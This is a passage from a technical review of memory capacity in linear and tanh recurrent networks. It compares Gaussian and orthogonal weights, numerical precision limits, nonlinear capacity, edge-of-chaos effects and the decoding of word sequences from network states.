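Delay lines reach this bound exactly, and large random orthogonal networks reach it in the annealed approximation, where J(k) = αᵏ/η. In both cases m(k) falls below one half at the lag where J(k) falls below 1.

The bound explains why extra units did not help in the table above. If W is a normal matrix (one with perpendicular eigenvectors, such as an orthogonal or symmetric matrix) and v has length 1, J(k) sums to exactly 1/ε over all lags. At ε = 0.01 the total is 100, so at most 100 lags can have J(k) of 1 or more, and no normal network, however large, can recover half the variance at more than 100 lags. A random orthogonal network reaches only 37 lags because it divides the total unevenly, with J(k) above 1 for recent inputs.

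Delay lines are not normal, so they can exceed this total. According to the slides of a talk by Ganguli, the total for a line with N units and links of strength g stays bounded when g is below 1, grows like log N when g equals 1, and grows in proportion to N when g is above 1. When g = 1, the input keeps its size but picks up one more unit's worth of noise at each step, so J(k) = 1/(ε(k + 1)), and the sum of 1/(k + 1) grows like log N. When g is above 1, the network amplifies the input and the noise travelling with it equally, so the noise that enters later is small by comparison. If g² = 2, for example, J(k) never falls below 1/(2ε), but the variance of the activity doubles at every unit. According to Ganguli and colleagues, a network can reach the highest possible total only if it amplifies its input for a time of order N and has input weights that match its architecture.

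Tiňo and Rodan (2012), in *Short Term Memory Quantifications in Input-Driven Linear Dynamical Systems*, relate the curve to the memory function of the same network without noise. Under some conditions on the matrices they prove that

m(k) = εJ(k) + a positive term

where m(k) is the noiseless value. Both terms measure the vector Wᵏv against a covariance matrix. For m(k) the matrix is S, which accumulates everything that enters along v. For εJ(k) it is Cₙ, which accumulates fluctuations of the same variance that enter along v and along the N − 1 directions perpendicular to it. More competing variance means a smaller recoverable share. In a normal network with 100 units, εJ(k) adds up to 1 over all lags and m(k) to 100, so the positive terms make up the other 99. Tiňo and Rodan give their sum as N − ε, but this takes the total of J(k) to be 1, and with their definition of J(k) the total is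 1/ε and the remainder N − 1.

J(k) shows whether noise has destroyed an old input, and m(k) shows whether a linear readout can separate it from the other inputs. In a noiseless network, J(k) is infinite for every input that still affects the state, but the sum of m(k) over all k is at most N.

### Why Gaussian weights lose old inputs sooner

People usually build a random recurrent network by drawing each entry of W independently from a normal or uniform distribution, then rescaling the matrix to the spectral radius they want. White and colleagues tested Gaussian matrices of several sizes, with noise of ε = 0.01/N and α = 0.999, averaging over 50 matrices for each size. They found that reach did not grow in proportion to N, although early work on reservoirs had suggested that almost any stable matrix could hold a long history. Larger values of α made m(k) irregular and highly variable from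 one matrix to the next. With small α and no noise, they expected nearly perfect recall of the last N inputs, but only with readout weights that grow exponentially with N.

This happens because the vectors v, Wv, W²v and so on can be nearly parallel even when they are linearly independent, as full capacity requires. In the two-unit network, v is (1, 1) and Wv is (0.8, 0.5). Wv has length 0.94, but only the part of it perpendicular to v, which has length 0.21, distinguishes the previous input from the current one.

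Ballarin and colleagues measured this perpendicular part in linear networks with 100 units, computing for every power j the component of Wʲv perpendicular to all the earlier vectors. They drew W with Gaussian, uniform or sparse Gaussian entries, or as a random orthogonal matrix, and scaled each to a spectral radius of 0.9. The component's length shrank at about the rate of 0.9ʲ with orthogonal weights and faster than any exponential with the other three kinds. They call this Krylov subspace squeezing, after the Krylov subspace, which is the space that v, Wv, W²v and later powers span.

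They also found a simple rule for the length of the new component, without proving it. It is close to the product of the j largest eigenvalues of W in absolute value. For matrices with independent random entries, a result called the circular law describes these eigenvalues. As N grows they spread evenly over a disc in the complex plane whose radius is the spectral radius. A disc with half the radius has a quarter of the area, so a quarter of the eigenvalues are less than half the maximum size. Ranked from the largest down, the eigenvalue with i others above it has a size of about ρ√(1 − i/N), where ρ is the spectral radius. The new component after j steps then has a length of about

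ρʲ × √[(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (j − 1)/N)]

The version that Ballarin and colleagues print has one factor of ρ under the root in place of ρʲ, but multiplying the eigenvalues gives a factor of ρ for every step. An orthogonal matrix has all its eigenvalues on the edge of the disc, so the factor under the root does not arise. For N = 100 and ρ = 0.9 the two estimates are:

| Steps j | Independent random entries | Orthogonal |
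|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 |
| 70 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0006 |
| 90 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.00008 |

The same estimate suggests why Gaussian networks failed White and colleagues' test. Even if ρ is almost 1, the square root still shrinks, roughly as exp(−j²/4N) for j well below N. The number of steps before the new component falls below a given length therefore grows like √N. For a length of 0.01, it is about 40 steps with 100 units and about 83 with 400.

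Other comparisons of linear networks also favour rotations. *Input-to-State Representation in linear reservoirs dynamics* (2020) compares the memory curves of four kinds of network with 100 units: random matrices, symmetric random matrices, delay lines and rings. The ring, which is a scaled orthogonal matrix, gave the richest encoding of the input.

### Rounding and ridge penalties

If the new component of Wᵏv has length r, a readout that uses this component to isolate the input must multiply it by about 1/r, which multiplies the noise along that direction by the same factor. Noise therefore obscures the oldest inputs first, because their components are the shortest. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is larger than the new component after about 26 steps in the Gaussian network of 100 units and after about 44 in the orthogonal one.

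Rounding has the same effect, with an error that depends on the arithmetic precision. The best readout requires the inverse of C, which contains the squares of these lengths. In double precision, adding a number smaller than about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 1 gives 1. By the estimate above, the squared length in the Gaussian network falls below this limit after about 60 steps. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, the limit is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which the squared length reaches after about 38 steps. In the orthogonal network, the squared length stays above the double-precision limit for all 100 steps but reaches the single-precision limit after about 76.

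Ballarin and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of C for five common kinds of W with 50 and 150 units. Some were below the limit of double precision, and numerical software treats them as zero. A longer simulation does not help, because with more data the estimated covariance approaches the same nearly singular matrix.

Ridge regression, the standard remedy for an unstable regression, does not restore the lost memory either. It keeps the readout weights moderate by adding a constant λ to the diagonal of C before inverting it. In a direction where the state has variance μ, this multiplies the weight by μ/(μ + λ). Directions with large variance barely change, but those with variance far below λ almost disappear from the readout, and recovering old inputs depends most on these low-variance directions. In a random orthogonal network, noise also adds a constant, η, to the diagonal of C. A ridge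 penalty of 0.1 without noise therefore gives the same readout weights as noise of 0.01 with α = 0.9, where η is also 0.1.

Ballarin and colleagues avoid the inversion by computing m(k) from the matrix whose columns are v, Wv, W²v and so on. They use a singular value decomposition to separate the lengths of the directions, which cause the trouble, from an orthonormal basis that determines m(k), and then discard the lengths. They also average the result over 1,000 random choices of v to reduce the remaining numerical error, which is valid because the input weights do not affect m(k) without noise. The resulting curves agree with a capacity of N, whereas direct inversion did so only for matrices that avoid squeezing by construction, such as orthogonal ones.

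They are right that numerical error caused the shortfall in earlier measurements of the quantity they define. But a probe can use only the activations a computer has stored, so it cannot recover a component that rounding has removed. The shortfall therefore matters for predicting what a probe will find, and it differs greatly between Gaussian and orthogonal weights, even though both have a capacity of N in exact arithmetic.

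Ballarin and colleagues' criticism of two other papers needs similar care. In *Sparsity in Reservoir Computing Neural Networks*, Gallicchio (2020) varied the number of connections in networks of 100 tanh units with a spectral radius of 0.9. He tried all 10,000 combinations of 1 to 100 recurrent connections into each unit and 1 to 100 input connections, with 50 random networks for each. Memory was greatest when the input reached only one unit and fell as it reached more. The number of recurrent connections mattered little once each unit had about 20. Ballarin and colleagues present the paper as an argument for sparse recurrent matrices and attribute the result to numerical error. But Gallicchio's main finding concerned the input weights, and their proof that input weights do not matter covers only linear networks without noise, so it does not refute his result for tanh networks.

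Ballarin and colleagues also object to *Tailoring Echo State Networks for Optimal Learning* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Yan and Liu, 2017), which uses the average absolute eigenvalue of W as a guide to memory. In its networks of 400 tanh units, a larger average went with weaker correlations between units and higher memory capacity. The capacities were all small, at most 17 for most networks and 20 for a ring, which Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues attribute to large inputs that drive the units into their nonlinear range. In exact linear networks, the average has no effect on total capacity. It plausibly matters in practice, though, because under the product rule for squeezing, large eigenvalues keep the new components long. The average is two thirds of the spectral radius for a matrix that obeys the circular law and equals the spectral radius for an orthogonal matrix.

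### Memory without inverting the covariance

Haruna and Nakajima (2026), in *Memory Uncertainty Relation and Harmonic Memory in Random Recurrent Networks*, ask how much a readout recovers if it leaves out C⁻¹ altogether. They use weights proportional to Wᵏv, the direction in which the input at lag k lies, and adjust only their overall size. The share of the input's variance that this readout recovers is

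h(k) = |Wᵏv|⁴ / ((Wᵏv)ᵀ C (Wᵏv))

where |Wᵏv| is the length of the vector. In the two-unit network without noise, the readout for the current input just adds the two activations and h(0) is 0.54. Unit 2 alone gives 0.75 and the best readout 0.84.

Since the best readout is at least as good as any other, m(k) ≥ h(k). Haruna and Nakajima's proof of this also shows when the two are equal. The eigenvectors of C are N perpendicular directions in which the state varies independently, with variances μ₁ to μ_N. Each direction has a ratio |Wᵏv|²/μᵢ, weighted by the fraction of the squared length of Wᵏv that lies in that direction. With these weights, m(k) is the arithmetic mean of the ratios and h(k) is their harmonic mean, which is why they call h(k) the harmonic memory. The two means are equal only if the state has the same variance in every direction in which Wᵏv has a nonzero component.

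They call the inequality an uncertainty relation because 1/h(k) measures how strongly the state fluctuates along Wᵏv relative to the trace that the input leaves there. The product of 1/h(k) and m(k) is at least 1, so if the network remembers an input poorly, these relative fluctuations must be large.

For the distributed shift register, m(k) and h(k) are exactly equal. For random orthogonal matrices with 1,600 units, both were close to White and colleagues' formula αᵏ/(αᵏ + η), and the gap shrank as N grew. For Gaussian matrices of the same size, a clear gap remained at noise levels of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02, and it seemed not to close with larger N. A probe on an orthogonal network would therefore lose little by ignoring the correlations between units, but a probe on a Gaussian network needs the inverse covariance, which causes numerical problems.

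The state's variance is accordingly spread over more directions with orthogonal weights than with Gaussian weights. Gallicchio measures this spread with the effective dimension, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues of C divided by the sum of their squares, which equals N when all directions have the same variance. For 800 units, α = 0.9 and noise of 0.01, Haruna and Nakajima report an effective dimension of 0.658N for orthogonal weights and 0.220N for Gaussian weights, or about 526 and 176 dimensions.

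They found that adding noise to a network can increase its measured memory when the readout discards every direction in which the variance of the state is below a fixed threshold, as researchers do when they reduce activations to their main components before fitting a probe. Take a shift register with 800 units, α = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1. Without noise, the variances of its directions are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and only the first 22 exceed the threshold, so the capacity is 22. Noise of 0.01 raises the variances of all 800 directions above the threshold, and the capacity rises to about 24.6 even though the noise degrades each input. More noise lowers the capacity.

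Haruna and Nakajima call the effect noise-induced memory. It was weaker in Gaussian networks, and they note that it does not occur if the readout keeps a fixed number of directions. The noise restores access to inputs that the threshold had excluded, but it adds no information. Without the threshold, any noise reduces memory capacity under the sum rule. With little noise, the harmonic readout in Gaussian networks outperformed the thresholded one, because the direction Wᵏv retains part of the input that lies below the threshold.

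Haruna and Nakajima also reply to a recent criticism that we can learn little about a network's design from its memory capacity, since almost every linear network without input noise reaches the maximum. They point out that noise affects the state's fluctuations differently in different architectures, and that the values of m(k) at individual lags together contain more information than their total. The comparison between Gaussian and orthogonal weights supports both points.

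### Weights chosen to hold history

Some recent sequence models use state-space layers, which have a linear state equation like the one above at their core and start training from recurrent weights chosen for memory. In 2020 Albert Gu and colleagues introduced HiPPO (high-order polynomial projection operators), a scheme that chooses W and v so that the N numbers in the state are the coefficients of a polynomial approximating the input history. The state equation updates these coefficients as each input arrives. In the version that uses Legendre polynomials, the weights come from a continuous-time matrix with entries −√((2n+1)(2k+1)) below the diagonal, −(n+1) on it and zero above it, where row n and column k count from 0. A discretization step converts this matrix into W. The limit of N still applies, because the state has only N coefficients, but the scheme uses them to summarize a long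 history smoothly. Such a layer is untrained at initialization, but its weights are not random in the sense of this section, so memory estimates for Gaussian matrices do not apply to it.

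## What saturating units do to memory

A tanh unit hardly changes small numbers but squashes large ones, mapping 0.1 to 0.0997, 1 to 0.76 and 3 to 0.995. At each step, the function is applied to the sum of Wx(t−1), which carries the past, and v s(t), which brings the new input. If the past contributes 0.5 to a unit instead of 0, the unit's activation rises by 0.46 when the new input contributes nothing, but by only 0.008 when the new input contributes 2.5. The network therefore stays nearly linear and keeps its memory when inputs are small, but large inputs overwrite most of what the units held.

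The trace of an old input passes through the curve again at every step, and each time it shrinks by the slope at the point where the unit happens to be. The slope is 1 at zero, 0.42 at 1 and 0.01 at 3. Haruna and Nakajima (2019), in *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos in driven random recurrent networks*, calculated the average effect in large networks with weak Gaussian input and an S-shaped function close to tanh. They drew the recurrent weights independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance g²/N, which gives a spectral radius of about g. On average, such a network carries traces as a linear network would if one multiplied all its weights by the mean slope, which is 1/√(1 + πA/2), where A is the variance of the total input to a unit. The value of m(k) for a readout from one unit then changes with each further lag by the factor

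r = g² × (mean slope)²

For g = 1, their formulas give r = 0.88 at an input variance of 0.01, 0.67 at 0.1 and 0.30 at 1. The derivation assumes weak input, so the last value is only a rough guide.

The input weights v affect the memory of a network with saturating units, though they do not affect that of a noiseless linear network. Doubling every input weight has the same effect as doubling every input, and both push the units towards the flat part of the curve. This may be why Gallicchio's tanh networks had the most memory when the input reached a single unit, since the other 99 units then received it only through the recurrent weights.

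### From N to 1 by input scale

Changing only the input scale can take a random network from the largest possible memory capacity to the smallest. *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2025) proves this for an idealized S-shaped activation function. The function returns its argument unchanged when the argument's absolute value is below some δ, and returns +1 or −1 when it is above some larger value D. The inputs are coin flips, +σ or −σ, so σ is the input scale. The largest singular value of W, written ‖W‖, is below 1. The input weights are all nonzero, with absolute values from v_min to v_max.

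The proof for large inputs compares how much the past and the new input can contribute to a unit. No activation exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the state vector has length at most √N, and Wx(t−1) has length at most √N‖W‖. In absolute value, the past therefore contributes at most √N‖W‖ to any unit, while the new input contributes at least σv_min. If σ is larger than (√N‖W‖ + D)/v_min, the total at every unit exceeds D in absolute value, and the new input determines its sign. The network then has only two possible states, one for each input, and each is the negative of the other. The last input can be read from any single unit, so m(0) = 1. The state depends only on the last input, which is independent of earlier inputs, so m(k) = 0 at every other lag and MC = 1.

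If σ is below δ(1 − ‖W‖)/(√N v_max), the network has the same capacity as a random linear network, MC = N. To see why, let B = √N v_max σ/(1 − ‖W‖), which is smaller than δ under this condition, and suppose that the state has length at most B. Multiplying by W gives a vector of length at most ‖W‖B, and the new input adds a vector of length at most √N v_max σ. These bounds add up to B, so the total input to the units has length at most B. Since B is smaller than δ, every unit stays in the linear range, and the next state also has length at most B. A network that starts at zero therefore always behaves as a linear network, and the echo state property extends this to other starting states.

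True tanh is never exactly linear or flat. Ballarin and colleagues justify the idealization by the finite precision of computers. We can work out what this implies in single precision, where tanh(a) rounds to a when a is below about 0.0003 and to 1 when a is above about 9. With 100 units, input weights of +1 or −1 and ‖W‖ = 0.9, the theorem then guarantees MC = 1 for σ above 18 and MC = 100 for σ below 0.000003. The second guarantee also assumes a readout with unlimited precision, which a Gaussian network in particular would need.

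Ballarin and colleagues simulated networks with 30 units and ‖W‖ = 0.95, using orthogonal, sparse Gaussian and ordinary Gaussian W. As σ grew, the estimated capacity fell to 1 for all three. At the smallest σ, it came close to 30 for only some types of matrix, which is consistent with the numerical problems that squeezing causes.

They also conclude that a suitable σ can give a network any capacity between 1 and N, but the theorem covers only the two ends. The values in between would follow if MC changed continuously with σ, which the proof does not establish. Continuity is not obvious, because a readout with unlimited precision can amplify an arbitrarily small change in the state, so the capacity could jump.

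### What remains of memory capacity as a measure

Ballarin and colleagues conclude that the existing definition of memory capacity "has no practical value" for linear or nonlinear networks. This is right about a total quoted for a tanh network without the input scale, because the same network could have produced a very different total at another scale. Comparing the totals of two architectures at different scales also proves nothing about the architectures.

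But the theorem compares a network with itself at two scales. Between the two extremes, different networks at the same scale can have different curves m(k), which affects how far back a probe can reach. Someone probing an untrained model also cannot freely choose the input scale, because the initial weights and the size of the inputs determine it. The curve m(k) is therefore still informative when the input scale and the distribution of W and v are stated.

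Kleyko, Kymn and colleagues (2025) predict a curve of this kind in *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing*. Their inputs are random symbols, and for each lag a readout scores every symbol and picks the highest-scoring one. If the scores are Gaussian, their means and covariances determine the probability of picking the correct symbol. The theory's parameters include input scale, recurrent gain and, for tanh units, a leak, which is the share of its previous activation that a unit keeps. They report that measured accuracy agreed with the theory in thirty variants of echo state network, both linear and tanh, and they used the theory to find the parameters that maximize memory. Their recurrent matrices were random orthogonal matrices and permutations, so the agreement does not show that the theory would be as accurate for Gaussian weights.

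### Counting all functions of the past

Memory capacity leaves out the part of a tanh unit's activity that depends on powers and products of past inputs. Information processing capacity includes it. Inubushi and Yoshimura (2017), in *Reservoir Computing Beyond Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off*, credit this measure to Dambre and colleagues, who introduced it in 2012 as a generalization of memory capacity.

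The capacity for any function z of the input history, such as s(t−2)² or s(t)s(t−1), is the share of z's variance that the best linear readout recovers from the state. For z = s(t−k), it is m(k). Information processing capacity is the sum of these capacities over a complete set of uncorrelated functions, where complete means that weighted sums of the functions can approximate any function of the history with finite variance. If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the usual set consists of products of Legendre polynomials. Those of degree 1 to 3 are u, (3u² − 1)/2 and (5u³ − 3u)/2, and each factor in a product applies one polynomial to the input at one lag. The degree of a product is the sum of the degrees of its factors, and the capacities for the functions of degree 1 add up to memory capacity.

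The total over all functions is still at most N. The earlier proof for nonlinear networks still applies, because it requires only that the targets be uncorrelated with one another, and the functions in the set are. For each of the N uncorrelated combinations of activations, the functions' shares of the variance add up to at most 1. If the input history alone determines the state, the shares add up to exactly 1, because the set is complete. The total then equals N for tanh units, as it does for linear ones, provided that no activation is a weighted sum of the others.

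Ramachandran and Massar (2026), in *Information Processing Capacity of Stationary Physical Systems*, give a short version of this proof for systems without memory. They also prove that noise always keeps the total below the bound. Finite data, however, can greatly inflate the estimated total. With 50 units and 10,000 samples, a regression recovers about 0.005 of the variance of an unrelated target. There are about 3,000 functions of degree 5 or less of the last ten inputs, so spurious recovery alone could add 15 to a total whose true value cannot exceed 50.

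The saturated network in the theorem of Ballarin and colleagues has an information processing capacity of 1, because its state varies along only one direction. Saturation therefore reduces its memory without increasing its capacity to compute nonlinear functions of past inputs. Networks exchange memory for nonlinear capacity at moderate input scales, where the units respond nonlinearly without saturating.

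### Two units that trade recall for a product

Two units are enough to follow the conversion. Let the inputs be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Unit 1 receives only the current input, so its activation is a copy of that input up to a constant factor. Unit 2 receives the current input, the previous activation of unit 1 and a constant, with weights that make its activation

tanh(c(s(t) + s(t−1) − 1))

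The number c sets how much of the tanh curve the unit uses. When c is small, unit 2 holds c(s(t) + s(t−1) − 1) almost exactly. The readout, which may add a constant, can then subtract the right multiple of unit 1 to get s(t−1), so both inputs are perfectly recoverable.

When c is large, unit 2 is +1 if both inputs are +1 and −1 otherwise. That is the same as

½ (s(t) + s(t−1) + s(t)s(t−1) − 1)

The readout can again remove s(t) with the help of unit 1. What remains is half the sum of s(t−1) and s(t)s(t−1), two uncorrelated terms with the same variance. No linear readout can separate them, so it recovers half the variance of each. For intermediate values of c, one expands the activation in the same four terms and compares the coefficients:

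| c | m(0) | m(1) | Capacity for s(t)s(t−1) | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The three capacities add up to 2 in every row. The readout gains as much capacity on the product as it loses on s(t−1). The product is +1 when the two inputs match and −1 when they differ. A linear network has no capacity for that product at any scale.

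Unit 2 needs the constant −1 to produce a product of two inputs. Without a constant, reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of tanh's output, but a product of two inputs keeps its sign. Networks without such constants, called biases, lose linear recall and gain recall of products of three or five inputs instead.

### Memory against nonlinearity

Inubushi and Yoshimura compared tanh and linear units on the target sin(ν s(t−τ)), where a larger τ requires a longer memory and a larger ν a more strongly nonlinear function. They used 100 units with Gaussian weights and inputs uniform between −1 and 1, and for each target they took the best result over a grid of recurrent gains and input scales. Tanh units did better when the target was strongly nonlinear and τ was less than about four steps, while linear units did better when the target was nearly linear and τ was larger. They note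 that a linear network is the limit of a tanh network as the input scale goes to zero. Because the grid of input scales began at 0.2, part of the advantage of linear units at long delays may come from excluding smaller scales.

One way to explain the loss of memory is to follow two copies of a network whose inputs differ slightly at one step, and check whether the later difference between their states reveals the original difference. In a single linear unit, the difference shrinks by the same factor at every step, so a readout can undo the shrinkage. In a tanh unit, the factor depends on the slope of the tanh curve at the unit's current position, which depends on all the inputs that arrive in the meantime. A fixed readout cannot correct for a factor that changes from one sequence to the next.

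Mixing linear and saturating units avoids some of this memory loss. Inubushi and Yoshimura found that adding only a few linear units to a tanh network greatly improved performance on some tasks.

A network can also remember inputs for a long time and compute a nonlinear function of them if the inputs are small and the readout is extremely precise. Jaeger (2012), in *Long Short-Term Memory in Echo State Networks*, gave networks of 100 tanh units a stream of at least 10,000 random numbers, with a second input channel that marked two of them. The readout then had to output the average of the two marked numbers. No linear network can do this, because selecting the marked numbers requires multiplying the two channels. Jaeger scaled the inputs by 0.01 and used units that keep 99.9% of their previous activation at each step. All 100 networks succeeded, with a mean error of 0.00025 against an allowed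 error of 0.04. However, the readout weights had an average size of 1.6 billion. Rounding the activations to nine decimal places would introduce errors of up to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a weight of that size would amplify one such error to as much as 0.8, twenty times the allowed error.

### Where the capacity lies

The size of those weights points to a limitation of total capacity, which counts a function no matter how weak its trace in the state is. *Organization of computation in reservoir computing* (Abdalla and Rontani, 2026) measures the strength of these traces in 10,000 random tanh networks with 50 units, spectral radii between 0.1 and 1, input scales between 0.1 and 1, and random biases. The paper splits the state into directions that vary independently, as in diagonalizing the state covariance C, and calculates how much of the variance along each direction comes from functions of each degree.

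| Degree of function | Share of total capacity | Share of the state's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear recall) | 0.178 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.0015 |

Linear functions of past inputs explain almost all the activity of these networks, but they account for less than a fifth of what an ideal readout could extract. If the total capacity is close to its maximum of 50, linear recall amounts to about nine inputs. In networks without biases, linear functions made up 0.21 of the total and degree-3 functions made up 0.68. Even-degree functions contributed nothing, as the symmetry of tanh requires.

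In networks with a spectral radius of 0.9, Abdalla and Rontani found linear recall mainly in the strongest directions and nonlinear functions of successively higher degree in weaker ones. Larger inputs moved nonlinear functions into stronger directions but reduced linear recall. Abdalla and Rontani conclude that nonlinear capacity in weak directions is vulnerable to noise, which matters most for networks built as physical devices. A noisy or coarsely rounded state would thus behave much more like a linear memory than its total capacity suggests. Recall of old inputs is also vulnerable to noise when W is Gaussian, because those inputs lie in weak directions too.

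### Memory near the onset of chaos

In a chaotic network, a small difference between two states grows even though both receive the same inputs. The echo state property then fails, and part of the state's variance is unrelated to the input history. A large Gaussian network without input becomes chaotic when g exceeds 1. Input raises this threshold because it moves units to flatter parts of the curve, which damps differences. In Haruna and Nakajima's networks, the threshold rises from g² = 1 without input to 1.39, 1.50 and 1.64 for input variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04.

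Many researchers expected memory to be best near this transition, where a network responds strongly to inputs without being unstable. Bertschinger and Natschläger tested this in 2004 on networks of threshold units, which have only two possible activations. *Connectivity, Dynamics, and Memory in Reservoir Computing with Binary and Analog Neurons* (Büsing, Schrauwen and Legenstein, 2010) extended the study to units with between two and many possible activations, and varied the size of the weights and the number of connections into each unit. Performance was best near the transition. In binary networks, sparse connections made the transition more gradual and widened the range of good weights, while in networks with fine-grained activations the number of connections made little difference. One task was to compute the parity of several past inputs, which for inputs of +1 and −1 is their product.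 A linear network with a linear readout scores zero on this task. A peak on such a task therefore shows where a network best combines memory with nonlinearity, which need not be where linear recall is best.

Haruna and Nakajima did measure linear recall, for weak input that reaches every unit with weight +1 or −1. Their formulas for an input variance of 0.01 give these values for a readout from a single unit, with lags counted from 0:

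| g² | m(0) | All earlier inputs together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 1.39 (onset of chaos) | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The total only falls as the recurrent weights get stronger. It is largest, at 1, in a unit without recurrent connections, where all of it comes from the current input. Stronger weights first shift the total towards earlier inputs, and then nonlinearity and the network's own fluctuations reduce it. The sum over earlier inputs, however, peaks at a g² slightly above 1, where the network would be chaotic without input but is stable with it. Two other measures of memory, based on mutual information and Fisher information, peak in the same region. In simulations with 1,000 units, the total agreed well with the theory at every g², but the sum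 over earlier inputs did not when the recurrent weights were weak.

The table also shows that memory stays finite at the onset of chaos. Chaos begins when g² times the mean of the squared slope reaches 1, but the factor r uses the square of the mean slope, which is smaller. At the onset r is still about 0.95, so traces continue to fade.

Toyoizumi and Abbott had earlier analysed the same kind of network in the limit of vanishing input. In that limit, the onset of chaos returns to g² = 1, so the interval in which Haruna and Nakajima find their peak shrinks to that point. This is why the peak is at the edge of chaos for very weak input but clearly before it for stronger input.

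Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2016), in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, studied continuous-time tanh networks in which every unit received independent noise as input, and varied the coupling strength g and the input strength. The signal to recover was the component common to all the inputs. Total memory was again largest without coupling, where each unit remembers only through its own slow decay, and it dropped steeply once the network became chaotic. The memory that the network contributes beyond this decay peaked in a range where small differences between states grow at first but eventually die out. Memory at short lags was greatest near the start of this range, and memory at longer lags near its end, just before chaos.

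Discrete-time networks such as Haruna and Nakajima's do not have this range, because the growth of differences over one step determines whether they are chaotic. In continuous time, the directions in which differences grow keep changing, and fluctuating input makes them change faster, so no difference grows along one direction for long. The two studies therefore agree that network memory peaks before chaos, but in discrete time the peak lies where differences shrink on average at every step.

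All three theoretical studies assume a readout from a small fraction of the units, so that they can ignore correlations between activations. This limits how far their results apply to probes, which usually read the whole state. At the peak in the table, one unit recovers 9.5% of the variance of the current input. Under the approximation, K units recover K times as much, which exceeds 100% for eleven units. The approximation must fail before K reaches eleven, and correlations between units then determine what a readout can recover. Abdalla and Rontani examined the full state of a 50-unit network with a spectral radius of 1.9, well into the unstable range. Some linear recall survived, but in directions weaker than the fluctuations that the network generated itself.

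### Memory and network size

Noise limits how much memory extra units add to a linear network, and saturation tightens this limit. According to Inubushi and Yoshimura's summary of earlier theory, Ganguli and colleagues showed that the total of the Fisher memory curve in a network of saturating units grows at most like √N. The longest memory that Inubushi and Yoshimura cite for a nonlinear network grows like N/log N, in a design by Toyoizumi that uses the nonlinearity to correct errors. For randomly connected binary units, Büsing and colleagues found that both the memory capacity and the furthest lag recalled well grow only like log N, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 units adds no more lags than going from 100 to 200.

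## When the inputs are words instead of independent numbers

Word vectors in a text encoder usually contain several hundred numbers each, so they use up the capacity of N within a few steps. But a probe for words only has to pick the right word from a known list, which takes far less capacity than rebuilding the vector. Because words depend on one another, a probe can also guess an earlier word that has left no trace in the state.

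### Channels share the limit

For vector inputs the linear state equation becomes

x(t) = W x(t−1) + U a(t)

where a(t) is a list of d numbers, one per input channel, and U has one column of N weights for each channel. Suppose first that all the channels have variance 1 and are independent of one another and over time. The number in channel i at lag k then enters the state along the vector Wᵏuᵢ, where uᵢ is column i of U. The state covariance C is the sum of the matrices (Wᵏuᵢ)(Wᵏuᵢ)ᵀ over all lags and all channels, and the share that the best linear readout recovers is

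mᵢ(k) = (Wᵏuᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (Wᵏuᵢ)

These shares add up to N over all lags and channels, by the same trace argument as for a single channel. In a nonlinear network they add up to at most N.

The d channels therefore share a total capacity of at most N. Rebuilding one word vector exactly uses d of it, so full linear reconstruction reaches at most N/d steps. With N = 1,000 and d = 500, that is two steps, the current word and the one before it. A network of 300 units could not exactly rebuild even the current word.

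If the numbers in a word vector are correlated, d is the number of independent directions the vectors span. Vectors of 500 numbers that all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace would give a network of 1,000 units a reach of 20 steps. One-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the word's position and 0 everywhere else, are at the other extreme. With a vocabulary of D words, they span D − 1 directions once the average is subtracted.

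### Naming a word instead of rebuilding its vector

A readout can also spread its capacity over many words. In the network with N = 1,000 and d = 500, it could recover about 5% of the variance of every number in each of the last 40 word vectors. These estimates are too poor to reconstruct the vectors, but the 500 estimates for one word together give much stronger evidence of which word it was. At 5% of the variance, each estimate has a signal-to-noise ratio (signal variance divided by noise variance) of about 1/20. Comparing all 500 estimates with the vector of a candidate word gives a ratio of about 500/20 = 25, so the signal is about five times the standard deviation of the noise.

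With M words in the state, each of the d numbers in a word's vector has a signal-to-noise ratio of about N/(Md). Adding these d ratios gives about N/M for the whole word, so the length of the vector cancels.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, use this to predict how often the decoder identifies the right word. Their network is linear, W is orthogonal, and the state is zero before the first word. Each of the D words has its own input vector of N random entries, for example +1 or −1. After M words, the state is the sum of M input vectors, with the vector at lag k multiplied by W k times.

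To decode the word at lag k by best match, the decoder scores each candidate word by applying W to its vector k times, taking the dot product with the state and dividing by N. It then picks the candidate with the highest score. The scores are linear functions of the state, so a linear classifier can compute them, and only the final choice is nonlinear. The method does not use the inverse of C, which makes it the symbolic counterpart of Haruna and Nakajima's harmonic readout.

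The correct word's vector overlaps with its own copy in the state, which contributes exactly 1 to its score, because W does not change lengths. Every other word in the state contributes the overlap of two unrelated random vectors. That overlap is an average of N products with random signs, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√N. M such overlaps add up to noise with a standard deviation of about √(M/N), known as crosstalk. The correct candidate's score therefore averages 1 and a rival's averages 0. The gap between them, in units of the crosstalk, is

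s = √(N/M)

The lag does not appear, because nothing fades in this network. The first word is as easy to name as the last.

### The accuracy formula

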